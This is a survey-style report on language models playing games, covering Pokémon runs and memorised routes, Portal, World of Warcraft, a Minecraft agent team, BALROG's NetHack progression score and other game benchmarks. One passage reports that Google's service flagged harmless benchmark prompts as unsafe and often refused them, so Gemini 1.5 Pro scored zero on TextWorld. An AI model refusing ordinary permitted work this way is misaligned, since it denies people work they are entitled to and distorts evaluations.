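A month later, in June 2026, Anthropic announced on its launch page for Claude Fable 5 that the model had beaten Pokémon FireRed, the 2004 remake of Red, with a "minimal, vision-only harness". The model received only screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or information from the game's memory, so the help that Hershey had been adjusting for over a year was apparently no longer necessary. Anthropic showed a time-lapse video of the whole game, but didn't publish the harness, the number of steps, the cost or the number of attempts.

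On 13 July, qingze tried to replicate the run with a home-made harness of about 800 lines. At each step, Fable 5 received one screenshot and the text of its own notes, and could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 steps, the harness replaced the history with a summary written by the model. The prompt included a warning to treat the notes as guesses, because a small model in an earlier test had written that all directions were blocked and then relied on that note for 1,800 steps. The game was a Chinese fan translation, so Fable 5 had to read Chinese characters in a coarse pixel font.

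Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 steps, at a cost of $65.40. When the run ended at 2,000 steps, it had beaten four more trainers on the road to Mt. Moon. It still bumped into walls it should have remembered. However, it discovered early on that the player can jump down ledges but not up them, wrote this down, and never tried to climb one again.

This single run supports the first eighth of the claim, and the rest is a shaky extrapolation. qingze estimates that a full game would take tens of thousands of steps and cost a few thousand dollars, based on the 25 hours a person needs and the 19 minutes that had passed on the game's clock. Scaling by those times actually gives about 158,000 steps and $5,800. Multiplying the steps and cost of the first badge by eight gives about 14,000 steps and $520, which is surely too low given the dungeons still to come.

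qingze writes that the game kept running while the model thought, but the game's clock advanced by only 19 minutes in a session of 6 hours 45 minutes, so the game probably stood still most of the time. This makes little difference in a game that waits for the player.

qingze's more important finding is that the model's reasoning contained details the game had not shown it. At step 78, just after choosing Bulbasaur, Fable 5 wrote that its rival was about to pick Charmander and challenge it, and that it should then go to Viridian City, collect "Oak's Parcel" at the shop and bring it back. The parcel was first mentioned in the game 141 steps later. The names on the screen were in Chinese, but the model used the English ones in its notes and reasoning, including "Viridian" 304 times. The prompt had told the model in capitals not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon games.

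The harness can restrict what the model sees during the run, but neither it nor the prompt can remove knowledge already in the model's weights. qingze concludes that Fable 5 got its overall route from memory and used vision to follow it step by step.

To test this, qingze ran Fable 5 on a Chinese version of Crystal with the same harness. In 763 steps, spread over several restarts, it never got past Route 29, the first road. It correctly worked out how the ledges functioned and searched for gaps, but didn't find the way through. In FireRed it had crossed the first road in both directions and delivered the parcel by step 278.

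qingze argues that Fable 5 plays well to the extent that it remembers the game in detail. The Crystal test fits this, but it is weak evidence. Crystal is also an old and thoroughly documented game, its road has a different layout, and its picture is smaller and coarser than FireRed's. The money ran out before the model had spent even half as many steps on Crystal as it had on the first badge. A better test would be FireRed with its map rearranged, so that memory would point the wrong way, and qingze planned to try something of this kind next.

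Other runs show the extent of the contamination. Gemini 2.5 Pro got past Cerulean City sooner than Claude because it remembered that the exit was behind a tree on the east side. Later Claude models also knew this, along with the rough locations of dungeon exits and important items, but they seem to know little about how to solve individual puzzles. Opus 4.5 knew the plot of Pokémon Red well and still spent more than 160,000 steps in two buildings.

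### Portal and World of Warcraft

Portal (2007) is a 3D puzzle game. The player shoots two linked holes onto walls, floors or ceilings, and whatever enters one comes out of the other at the same speed. Many puzzles require falling into one hole to be flung out of the other. A hobbyist known as CozyBlaze had OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, play it on 4 and 5 September 2026. Rocky (2026) reports in *Incredible! A foreign developer had GPT-6 Astra play Portal on its own* that the model finished the game in 23 hours and 43 minutes, without a walkthrough or hints and with web search turned off.

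The harness paused the game while the model was thinking. Each time, the model received a small screenshot and the character's exact position and viewing angle, then wrote a sequence of movements covering up to 99 seconds, which the game carried out. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that a video without the pauses runs to about two hours, so the model spent roughly nine-tenths of the 24 hours thinking. tbreak estimates that a person would normally finish in an afternoon.

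The run used 434.8 million tokens, about 130,000 for each of its 3,336 tool calls. This would have cost $571 at OpenAI's prices, but CozyBlaze's $200 monthly subscription covered it. 98% of the tokens were text the model had already processed, which OpenAI bills at a discount. At the full price of $10 per million, these tokens alone would have cost over $4,200.

tbreak reports that Astra's Portal run also used a new memory system. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can keep notes when its context window fills, instead of compacting the context, and can search everything in earlier windows, including details it left out of the notes. There is no comparison run without this system, so how much it helped is unknown.

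CozyBlaze said people shouldn't treat the run as a benchmark. The exact coordinates turn part of a visual puzzle into arithmetic, and pausing the game removes any need for quick reactions. An overloaded service also interrupted the session, which resumed in a faster mode. The levels are always the same and many people have written about them, so turning off web search didn't make them unfamiliar. Still, GPT-6 Astra finished a whole 3D game within a day, less than a year after Claude spent weeks in Silph Co.

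A month later, the same model played World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game, without receiving any images. *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* (Downing, 2026) reports that the model cleared the starting zone for orc characters in 40 minutes without dying. A harness called agent-wow connected the model to a private server, and the model handled nearly everything else.

克雷西 (2026), writing for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports in *GPT-6 Astra盲打魔兽世界，40分钟刷穿新手村* that GPT-6 Astra first wrote a Python program to perceive World of Warcraft. The program read 28 types of message from the server and kept an up-to-date record of creatures, positions and health. For quests, the model read the server's database, which lists every task and the location of every character. It then wrote a route-finding program in C++ that used the server's navigation maps. These maps were wrong in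 a few places, so its character walked through walls.

Like experienced players, the model sold junk, switched to better weapons, learned new skills before entering the last cave, and took on two quests there at once. According to 克雷西, the prompt didn't mention any of this. But the starting zone is easy by design, and the model could read the server's files, which an ordinary player can't do. The run mostly tested whether the model could write software that plays the game, which is much closer to what language models were already good at. The developer next wants to see whether one agent can get from level 1 to level 80, and whether 25 of them can complete a difficult late dungeon together.

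### Four agents in Minecraft

In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) of Google DeepMind applied the programming approach to a whole game of Minecraft. The player starts with nothing in a randomly generated landscape. To finish the game, the player has to make tools, gather materials in a second world called the Nether, find an underground stronghold, and kill a dragon in a third world called the End. The researchers gave four agents this goal on Easy difficulty and let them divide the work themselves.

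Each agent controlled its character by writing programs with Mineflayer, a general library for Minecraft bots. The agents talked through the game's chat and shared a memory. In 27 hours and 14 minutes, they wrote 2,783 programs and killed the dragon. They had iron tools after 14 minutes and entered the End after 13 and a half hours. Destroying the ten crystals that heal the dragon took another 13 hours. The researchers could have stopped the run but never intervened. As far as Faldor and colleagues know, no AI agents had completed the game autonomously before.

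A randomly generated world has no walkthrough, so memorised directions explain less here than in Pokémon, though the models surely knew the order of the necessary steps. The agents pursued one goal for more than a day, through a long chain of steps that depended on each other. This is good evidence that the team could stay coherent over a long horizon while its programs handled the second-by-second play.

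The agents also died 605 times, an average of once every eleven minutes per character. In Minecraft a dead player comes back and can try to recover the items they dropped, and the agents learned to collect each other's dropped items. In NetHack, where death is permanent, all four characters would probably have been gone within the first hour or two.

### How much a single run can establish

One finished game proves that a model can finish it with that harness, but is weak evidence of how often it would. A model with a 5% chance of finishing could still succeed on its first try. The success rate is even harder to judge because people announce successes more readily than failures. If twenty hobbyists each try something that has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Readers of the FireRed announcement can't tell how many attempts Fable 5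 took to finish the game.

A Pokémon game has no point at which the player has definitely lost, so a failed run is one that somebody stopped before the model finished. Opus 4.5 might have got through Victory Road if Hershey had let it run much longer.

Even on the same harness, models differ in how much they do per step. On qingze's harness, Fable 5 averaged 3.3 button presses per call, while Opus 4.8 never sent more than three. One call in Portal could cover a minute and a half of movement, and one program in Minecraft could run even longer. A model that sends more at a time needs fewer steps, whether or not it plays better. Opus 4.7 might have needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress, even if it needed fewer steps.

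A label such as "vision-only" is not a reliable guide to what help a model had. qingze examined nine public harnesses for Pokémon and found only one that gave the model nothing but screenshots, and that one stopped after 100 turns. Some harnesses gave the model coordinates from the game's memory, even though their developers claimed that it saw only the screen. In another, the screenshot never reached the model.

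Over the series, Hershey removed several things from his harness, including a second Claude that criticised the first one's decisions, hints about the graphics and much of the general advice. He also added the tools that Opus 4.7 had. No one has run the older models on the newest version to separate the effect of the harness from that of the model. Karten and colleagues try to address this in their standardised tests, described later, by giving every model the same harness.

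The Claude series still supports a rough trend, since the game and the developer stayed the same while the models changed. Opus 4.6 needed about 30,000 steps to reach a place that had taken Opus 4.5 over 200,000, and it did so without the later change in button strings. The difference is too large to attribute to small adjustments in the harness, but each model had only one run, so luck in Silph Co. and the mansion could account for a good part of it.

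## BALROG and the measurement of progress in NetHack

The Pokémon playthroughs used different harnesses, and most models got a single attempt. BALROG, the suite of game tests released in November 2024, runs every model on the same games several times through the same simple harness. The usual measure of progress in NetHack also comes from BALROG.

Paglieri and colleagues built BALROG from six existing research environments. By their estimate, people master BabyAI in seconds and NetHack in years.

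| Environment | What the agent has to do | Games per model | Scoring | Best text-only average in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Follow an instruction, such as fetching a key, in a small grid of rooms | 5 tasks, up to 25 games each | All or nothing | 77.6% (GPT-4o) |
| TextWorld | Find a treasure, cook a meal or collect a coin in a house described in words | 3 tasks, 20 games each | Share of the goal completed | 42.1% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
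| Baba Is AI | Solve puzzles by pushing around the words that form the rules | 40 puzzles, up to 5 games each | All or nothing | 43.9% (Llama 3.2 90B) |
| Crafter | Survive and make tools in a flat imitation of Minecraft | 10 games | Share of 22 achievements | 33.1% (GPT-4o) |
| MiniHack | Get through mazes, fights and boulder puzzles on small levels made with NetHack's engine | 8 tasks, 5 games each | All or nothing | 15.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
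| NetHack | Get as far as possible in the full game | 5 games | BALROG progression | 1.57% (o1-preview) |

*AutoMem* (2026), a paper on teaching models to manage their own memory, also adopts the counts in the last three rows as BALROG's defaults.

Paglieri and colleagues maintain a leaderboard that ranks models by their average score across the environments, so NetHack counts for a sixth of the total, the same as BabyAI. A model with perfect scores elsewhere and zero on NetHack would average 83%.

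### What the agent sees

A game starts with a prompt that explains the rules, lists the legal actions and offers a few tips. At every step, the model gets a description in words and replies with one action. In Crafter, it might read that there is a tree three steps to the north-west and a cow three steps to the west, and it has to work out the layout from that. In MiniHack and NetHack, it also gets the map drawn in keyboard characters.

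The harness shows the model its last 16 observations and the actions it took. The model has no notebook, no summary of earlier play and no way to run code. In NetHack, the harness saves space by keeping only the hero's current statistics and inventory list.

A window of 16 observations is plenty for BabyAI, where a game lasts around ten turns. It is too short for one of the TextWorld tasks, which hides a coin in a house with 40 rooms. The shortest route to the coin is 20 steps, so even a perfect player's first observation would drop out of the window before it arrived. GPT-4o found the coin once in 20 attempts. In a NetHack game of 10,000 steps, the window covers less than 0.2% of the game, and simple actions fill it quickly. To eat something, the agent has to choose "eat", read a prompt for which item to eat, and reply with a letter.

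Paglieri and colleagues deliberately kept the harness simple so anyone could test a new model without adjusting it. They also accept entries that use longer histories or better prompting strategies. They considered showing models a complete human game as an example, but one game of NetHack can exceed 700,000 tokens, which made the experiment too expensive in 2024.

All six environments generate their levels or draw them from large sets, so memorised routes are of little use, but general knowledge of a game still helps.

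### How the NetHack score works

Paglieri and colleagues rejected NetHack's own score, which the 2021 challenge used for its ranking, because it doesn't track how close a player is to winning. The game gives points for killing monsters, collecting gold and identifying objects, and a winning player may finish with a few hundred thousand points or several million.

ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* makes the stronger objection that an agent that maximised the score perfectly would never finish the game. Monsters keep appearing on every level, so the agent can stay where it is safe and collect points indefinitely. Some human players instead avoid killing monsters, because a hero with a low experience level meets weaker enemies later on.

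BALROG's replacement uses records of games played by people. For each dungeon level, Paglieri and colleagues worked out how often players who got that far went on to win. They did the same for each experience level, which rises as the hero kills monsters. An agent's score is

progression = max( f(d), g(x) ),

where d is the deepest dungeon level it reached, x is its highest experience level, and f and g are the two curves from the human games. The starting point counts as 0% and a win as 100%.

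In *NetHack Progression Metric*, Cupial gives the example of a hero who has reached dungeon level 15 and experience level 12. The dungeon level is worth 30% and the experience level 33%, and the score is the higher of the two, 33%.

| Furthest point reached | Progression |
|---|---|
| Dungeon level 1, experience level 1 | 0% |
| Dungeon level 3, experience level 4 | About 2.4% |
| Dungeon level 10 | 12.56% |
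| Dungeon level 15 | 30% |
| Experience level 12 | 33% |
| Winning the game | 100% |

The best single game in the 2024 tests, played by Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. Its score of 2.4% is calculated from published averages. The model's five games in that setting averaged 0.48%, with a standard error of 0.48 percentage points. Because no score can be negative, the average and standard error can be equal only if four of the games scored zero, so the fifth must have scored five times the average, or 2.4%.

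BALROG's NetHack score rises slowly over the early dungeon levels and faster after that. Going from level 1 to level 10 is worth 12.56 points, or about 1.4 per level. If the score rose in a straight line over 50 levels, level 10 would be worth about 18%. The next five levels are worth another 17.4 points, or about 3.5 each. The early levels earn less because many players reach them and then die, so reaching them is weak evidence that a player will win.

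A score of 20% means that about a fifth of the human players who got that far went on to win. It doesn't mean that the agent has played a fifth of the game. Nor does it mean that the agent has a 20% chance of winning from there, because those players may have reached that point in a much stronger position.

According to ICLR Blogposts, the progression score also changes too rarely to be much use in training, since an agent can do many useful things without gaining a dungeon or experience level. ICLR Blogposts suggests rewarding each map square the agent sees for the first time, much like the Pokémon Red experiments. Cupial's software does offer progression as a training reward. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* reports progression alongside the game's own score.

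### The first results, in 2024

In the 2024 tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 32.6% over the six environments and GPT-4o averaged 32.3%, a difference too small to rank one above the other. Llama 3.1 70B, a model anyone could download, came third with 27.9%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average of 21.0% is misleadingly low. Paglieri and colleagues gave it zero on TextWorld because Google's service flagged the harmless prompts as unsafe and often refused to answer. The model averaged 25.2% over the other five environments.

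The models did worst on the tasks that need planning. None solved any of MiniHack's boulder puzzles, in which the agent has to push four boulders onto four fountains without getting one stuck in a corner. They also finished none of the MiniHack quests, in which the agent may have to freeze a river of lava or float across it.

On NetHack, most models scored zero in every game, so the measure couldn't rank them. o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, scored highest at 1.57%. Reasoning alone didn't explain its lead, because the smaller reasoning model o1-mini scored 0.36%, about the same as GPT-4o, according to BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment*.

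Some deaths had little to do with missing knowledge. GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it described the danger correctly when asked in a separate conversation. Six models climbed the stairs out of the dungeon soon after the start, which ends the game at once. Only two of them, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B, recognised this as a mistake when asked. Paglieri and colleagues call this failure to act on knowledge a "knowing-doing gap". They asked only five questions, enough to show that the gap exists but not how large it is.

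### Images made several models worse

Paglieri and colleagues also ran the games with a picture of the current situation added to the text, and most models played worse. In NetHack the picture replaced the map drawn in keyboard characters. In BabyAI, Crafter and Baba Is AI the models still had all the text, so they could have ignored the picture and played as before.

The published averages for the two formats aren't directly comparable, because TextWorld has no pictures and drops out of the second one. Leaving it out of both gives these figures:

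| Model | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.8% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.2% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 30.9% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 30.5% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.6% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 18.9% | 8.4% |

Five of the seven models scored lower. GPT-4o and the two Llama models dropped by between 8 and 11 points, which is too much to attribute to chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained almost 5 points, but each of its averages has a standard error of about 2, so that gain could be due to chance. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that Claude did better because Anthropic had trained it to operate computers by looking at the screen.

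One possible explanation was that the models had seen few pictures like Crafter's flat, coarse tiles. Paglieri and colleagues tested this by redrawing Crafter with Minecraft's 3D graphics, which appear in many pictures online. Six of the seven models scored lower, although most of the differences were small, so unfamiliar artwork probably wasn't the main problem. The test isn't conclusive, because distances may be harder to judge in a 3D picture than on a flat grid.

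These results are for 2024 models. Claude Fable 5 finished Pokémon FireRed from screenshots alone in June 2026, so images no longer prevent a model from playing well. That run doesn't show whether Fable 5 would have played better with text.

The way the harness describes the game in text still matters in 2026. *GlyphBench* (2026) reran several BALROG environments, showing the game state as a grid of symbols instead of a list of objects and distances. All five models it tested improved on Crafter. The largest gain was GPT-6 Astra's on MiniHack, from 65% to 85%, even though MiniHack's usual display already includes a map. If each figure rests on BALROG's usual 40 games, a 20-point difference is about twice its standard error, so the true gain could be much smaller. Still, if a change in display can shift a leading model's score by anything close to 20 points, that is a reason to distrust small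 differences on the leaderboard.

### Where the scores stand in 2026

In an August 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro scores 58.1% overall, compared with about 32% for the best models of 2024. NetHack can't account for much of this gain. If Gemini 3 Pro averaged between zero and 20% on NetHack, it must have averaged between 66% and 70% over the other five environments.

BabyAI is now almost too easy to be a useful test. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026), a paper on agents that learn reusable programs, evaluates only one of the five BabyAI tasks because its basic agent already gets nearly everything right on the other four. In the remaining task, the agent must pick up one object and then go to another.

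Baba Is AI shows signs of the same thing. In August, Quesma (2026) tested models on *Baba Is You*, the commercial game that Baba Is AI imitates. Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash each reliably solved all eight opening levels on the first try. This is indirect evidence about BALROG, because its puzzles and harness are different. The commercial levels are also the same for every player, so the models may have trained on the solutions.

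MiniHack falls in between. GPT-6 Astra scored 65% with the standard display, more than four times the best text-only score of 2024, but left about a third of the games unsolved.

NetHack is much further from saturation. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *PRO-LONG* that the highest score in any released leaderboard game is 20.61%, by GPT-6 Astra. The best game in 2024 scored about 2.4%, so the record has risen more than eightfold in about two years. If depth rather than experience produced the new record, the hero reached around dungeon level 12 or 13, with some 40 levels still below and then the whole journey back up.

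A model that matched this record in every NetHack game and scored perfectly on the other environments would average 87% on BALROG. As scores on the easier environments rise, the average will therefore make the benchmark look increasingly close to finished, even though most of NetHack, its hardest game, remains unplayed.

### Five games of NetHack

GPT-6 Astra's 20.61% is its best score in five games. Its average over those games is between 4.1% (if it scored zero in the other four) and 20.61%. The 1.57% for o1-preview is an average, so comparing it directly with Astra's best score would exaggerate the progress.

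Five games is a very small sample for a game as unpredictable as NetHack. Fox and colleagues note that permanent death makes the result of a single game vary widely. Suppose an agent has a one-in-five chance in each game of getting deep enough to score 20%, and otherwise scores 2%. Its true average is 5.6%. About a third of five-game tests would include no high-scoring game and average 2%, while about a quarter would include two or more and average at least 9.2%. Someone comparing two such results could easily conclude that one model was four times better than another, even though both results came from the same model.

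GPT-4o's 2024 score of 0.37% shows that a published average can depend on a single game. Its standard error was also 0.37, which means that only one game scored above zero. BALROG's standard errors do show readers that the averages are uncertain, but they are rough when calculated from five games, four of which scored zero.

Running more games would fix this, but it is expensive with the newest models. The cost also grows as models improve, because a hero who survives longer takes more steps.

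### Diving, and the limits of the harness

The progression score gives the agent full credit for reaching a level, whatever happens next. A hero who runs down every staircase, arrives on dungeon level 10 without decent armour and dies on the next turn gets 12.56%, the same as a well-equipped hero who arrives in good health and could survive much longer. A hero who spends the same number of turns gathering equipment near the surface gets credit only for the experience levels gained in that time.

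This is less of a problem in the human games that produced the curve. People who want to win usually prepare before they go down, so depth was a fair sign of how well they were doing. Depth becomes a worse sign once an agent aims for it directly. BALROG encourages this, since its prompt includes the goal of getting as far as possible and advice to look for the stairs down.

The measure still has some use. No model managed to dive to dungeon level 10 in 2024, and an agent can't get very deep by running alone, because the monsters become too dangerous. Progression is also harder to raise safely than the in-game score. But a rise from 2% to 13% could come from better survival, more running or both. Reporting the dungeon level, experience level and cause of death separately would distinguish these explanations.

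The 16-observation window may also hold the models back. A model that can read hundreds of thousands of tokens gets only a small part of that, and it can't write down where it left a useful item or which staircase it came from. A low score might then reflect the information the harness discards rather than the model's ability. In newer work, researchers often drop this restriction. *Better, Faster, Stronger*, for example, gives its Crafter agent the full history of the game and a richer description of its surroundings.

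The limited context window seems to explain only part of the models' poor results in NetHack. Fox and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 a far longer context, files and programming tools. Its first games were still weak on average, although the best of them, in which it also had a searchable log of the game, scored 25.66%, beating the top score on the leaderboard. It improved more when it could keep that log from one game to the next, which BALROG's standard test doesn't allow.

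## Results on other game benchmarks

NetHack games are long, death is permanent, and a player needs to know hundreds of rules. BALROG's other environments differ from NetHack in too many ways to show which of these difficulties matters most. Seven other benchmarks help somewhat because they differ in whether the model gets pictures or text, whether the game waits while the model thinks, whether the model can recover from a mistake, and whether it already knows the game.

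Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs two game benchmarks. SpireClimb uses Slay the Spire, in which the player climbs a tower, fighting with a deck of cards and adding to it along the way. EBR-bench uses Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. *TEXTQUESTS* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) collects 25 text adventures that Infocom made in the 1980s. *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) covers six popular games, including Tetris, Super Mario Bros. and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. *SPEEDRUNBENCH* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) times models on nine games and compares them with human record holders. VideoGameBench (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on commercial games from the 1990s. Quesma's test of *Baba Is You* includes a harder set of levels after the opening ones discussed above.

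| Benchmark | Input | Does the game wait? | After a mistake | Is the game well known? | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpireClimb | The screen | Yes | Death ends the run | Yes, its sequel less so | 98% of runs won at base difficulty, 20% at the hardest (October 2026) |
| EBR-bench | Text and a map | Yes | The next playthrough starts afresh | No | Above the median person, sometimes level with the best (since September 2026) |
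| TextQuests | Text | Yes | The model can return to any earlier step | Yes | 31% progress without hints, 61% with them (2025) |
| lmgame-Bench | Pictures or text | Yes | Depends on the game | Yes | o3 and o1 led 13 models (2025) |
| VideoGameBench | Pictures | No, except in one version | Depends on the game | Yes | 0.48% completed (2025) |
| SpeedrunBench | Pictures, or none | Only frames of play count | One wrong input can ruin a run | Some of the games | No human record matched (October 2026) |
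| Baba Is You | Through coding tools | Yes | The model can experiment | Yes | 14 of 15 harder levels (August 2026) |

### Pictures or text

The best evidence on image input comes from lmgame-Bench, which ran the same games with and without a harness. The harness turns a Sokoban image into a list of positions, such as "Box at (2,3)", and can also give the model a record of recent moves and past failures. Without the harness, 40% of runs by models that can read images did no better than random play, and most models often scored zero on Sokoban and Ace Attorney, a courtroom game. With the harness, 86.7% of runs beat random play.

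Part of that gain comes from the reminders, but the list of positions also helped by itself. Gemini and o4-mini got much better at Sokoban when they no longer had to read the board from a picture. The comparison is harder to interpret for Super Mario Bros. and Ace Attorney, because OpenAI's o3 described the important parts of the screen. A weaker model therefore had o3's help in deciding what was important as well as in reading the image.

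For grid games in 2025, the evidence shows that picture input itself makes models play worse, which matches BALROG's results from the year before. This handicap has since shrunk for the best models. SpireClimb requires a model to click the right things on a screen, and GPT-6 Astra wins nearly every run at base difficulty. Weaker models still have trouble. When Fujinuma and colleagues had models play Pokémon Blue from screenshots, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 reached the first badge, but Kimi K3 got stuck near the start.

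The wording of the prompt also distorts scores, which is another reason to distrust small differences between models. According to *LMGAME-BENCH*, switching from one carefully written prompt to another could change a model's score by more than a standard deviation. Software that rewrites prompts and keeps the changes that raise the score reduced this variation by 34% to 64% in the number puzzle 2048.

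Games are still hard for language models when everything is in text. TextQuests has 25 games without pictures, in which the model types a command, reads what happened, and continues for up to 500 steps without tools. A person can need more than 30 hours for one of these games. Phan and colleagues marked the checkpoints a player must pass in each game, and a model's score is the share it reaches, averaged over all 25. They compare models with an ideal walkthrough and give no average for human players. Grok 4 scored highest, at 31.2%, just ahead of o3 at 30.9%.

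Many of the errors involved the model's own earlier actions. In Zork I, models were wrong about which room they had dropped a matchbook in. In Wishbringer, most models climbed a cliff and couldn't get back down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had used to climb it. As the games went on, models walked in circles, wrongly treated items as already picked up, and repeated old actions more often.

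In the Pokémon runs, compaction could easily explain this kind of forgetting. But in TextQuests, the model could read its whole history at every step, sometimes more than 100,000 tokens, and still made such mistakes, so a larger context window would not have fixed them.

These scores are from 2025. The closest successor is EBR-bench, another long game that models play mostly through text, and the leading models now do better on it than the median person. It doesn't include the cliff or the matchbook, so its results don't show whether newer models still make those mistakes.

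### Whether the game waits

In VideoGameBench, models received screenshots and a short description of the goal and controls, and the game kept running while they chose each action. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 0.48% of the benchmark. It completed 1.6% in a version that paused for each decision. Both scores are too close to zero to show how much of the difficulty came from time pressure, because a model that gets lost in the opening scene will do badly even when the game pauses.

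The closest later result to compare with that score is GPT-6 Astra's run through Portal in September 2026, though it used a different game and harness. The run suggests that leading models have overcome the problems that stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro even in the paused version. Portal was also paused, so the run doesn't show how quickly these models can react.

Fujinuma and colleagues describe the online part of SpeedrunBench, where the model plays from screenshots, as real-time. But they define a game so that it advances by one frame per action, and they measure play in frames. The measure therefore appears to include detours but not the time a model spends thinking. At about 60 frames a second, Opus 5 took 45 minutes of play to reach the first badge in Pokémon Blue, GPT-5.6 Sol took 79 minutes, and Grok 4.6 took a little over two hours. The human record is 11 minutes.

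So estimates of how much real-time play lowers a model's performance are still mostly guesswork. A good test would have one of the 2026 models play the same action game twice, once with the game paused while the model decides what to do and once in real time.

### How much room there is for error

In Slay the Spire, as in NetHack, death ends the run. Injuries also carry over from one fight to the next, and the game offers different cards each time. Even so, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models went from barely winning to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty in six months. Permanent death alone evidently does not prevent language models from winning.

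Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that GPT-6.1 Sol has the highest win rate of any model on the game's hardest setting, at 20%. GPT-6 Astra wins 17% of runs, down from 98% at base difficulty, and the other models win almost none. Top human players win an estimated 85%.

Astra plays the same game at both settings, so the fall from 98% to 17% comes from the difficulty setting. The comparison isolates the effect of room for error fairly well, but it doesn't separate the effects of the different changes the harder setting makes.

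Small differences in skill add up over a run. If each run had 50 dangerous moments, a player who wins 98% of runs would die at 0.04% of those moments, a top player who wins 85% would die at 0.3%, and Astra at the hardest setting, which wins 17%, would die at 3.5%. Astra would survive about 96 or 97 of every 100 dangerous moments and still lose most of its runs.

Fujiwara (2026), in *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究。安全第一すぎて死ぬ*, reports on a paper in which models including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1 played Slay the Spire at the highest difficulty. They struggled in the second half of the game and died because they played too safely. This is plausible because the player has to take risks early to build a deck that can win later. If it is the main cause, the models lose more from misjudging which risks are worth taking than from carelessness, and telling them to be more careful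 would make them play worse.

A specialist program, which 8e9f describes in *Amber Eye*, does far better. It started with almost no knowledge of the game and learned by playing 13.8 million games on a desktop computer over about a month. Playing one character, the Ironclad, at top difficulty, it won 90 of 100 games and examined about 262,000 positions per move. SpireClimb may use other characters or rules, so the difference of 70 percentage points is only a rough measure of the reverse transfer gap, but a change of character is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

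TextQuests tests more directly whether models do better when they can undo mistakes. It saves the game at every step, and the model can go back to any of these points. Phan and colleagues saw a notable improvement when models had this option. The game and the models stayed the same, so the improvement comes from being able to undo mistakes, at least for 2025 models. In Sokoban, one wrong push can make a level impossible, but its low scores are weaker evidence that permanent mistakes hurt models, because it differs from the other games in lmgame-Bench in many other ways.

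### Knowing the game already

Memorization can distort scores on Ace Attorney. *LMGAME-BENCH* reports that models did better the more closely their output resembled fan-published transcripts of the game's dialogue. Masking the names, paraphrasing the text and making the models reason about the evidence removed this correlation, and the ranking then followed the quality of their reasoning. In Super Mario Bros., a few models could partly put shuffled frames of the first level in order, but this ability had little relation to how well they played.

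Slay the Spire is nearly ten years old, so Epoch also tested Astra on the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, twice its rate in the original. That setting is easier than the original's, and top players win about 95% of runs there. Astra's win rate was 20% of the top human rate in the original and 37% in the sequel. Memorised details of the original therefore can't explain all of Astra's success, though the sequel is still familiar because it shares many of the original's rules.

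SpeedrunBench pairs Pokémon with Tuxemon, a similar free game that far fewer people have written about. Ten models were given a complete record of the button presses in a slow run to the first gym and had 200 turns to make it faster. Every model shortened the Pokémon run at least slightly, but four never produced a Tuxemon run that reached the gym. Greater familiarity with Pokémon could explain this difference, but two models cut the Tuxemon run by 6 to 7%, while none cut the Pokémon run by more than 1%. The maps also differ, and one starting run may have left more room for improvement than the other.

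Fujinuma and colleagues add that the models' rankings on the two games correlated at −0.18, and take this as evidence that results on famous games don't predict results on unfamiliar ones. With ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5. The Pokémon results are also so close together that their order is probably mostly due to chance.

Giving a model the knowledge it lacks is a cleaner way to study familiarity. In some runs, TextQuests included Infocom's official hint booklets, which give cryptic clues in stages. Grok 4's progress rose from 31.2% to 61.4%, and Claude Opus 4's from 26.4% to 60.5%. DeepSeek R1 gained less, rising from 15.2% to 23.8%. Knowledge clearly helps, and stronger models make more use of it. Yet even with all the hints, Opus 4 finished only four of the 25 games, more than any other model. The 500-step limit may explain some of the unfinished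 games.

*Baba Is You* is unusual because the player can change its rules during a level. General knowledge of the game isn't enough to solve a new level. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 14 of the 15 levels in the harder set, called the Lake, with one attempt per level (Migdał, *Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro*). Gemini 3.6 Flash, the previous version, solved six. None of the 14 models tested solved the last level, Sunken Temple.

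Migdał checked whether the models already knew the solutions and found no sign that they did, which makes it less likely that they had trained on them. He gives no human scores, and the exact ranking means little because the models ran on several harnesses. Still, unusual rules no longer seem to be a serious obstacle in a puzzle with a small board. GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, is consistent with this (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

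### Getting better with practice

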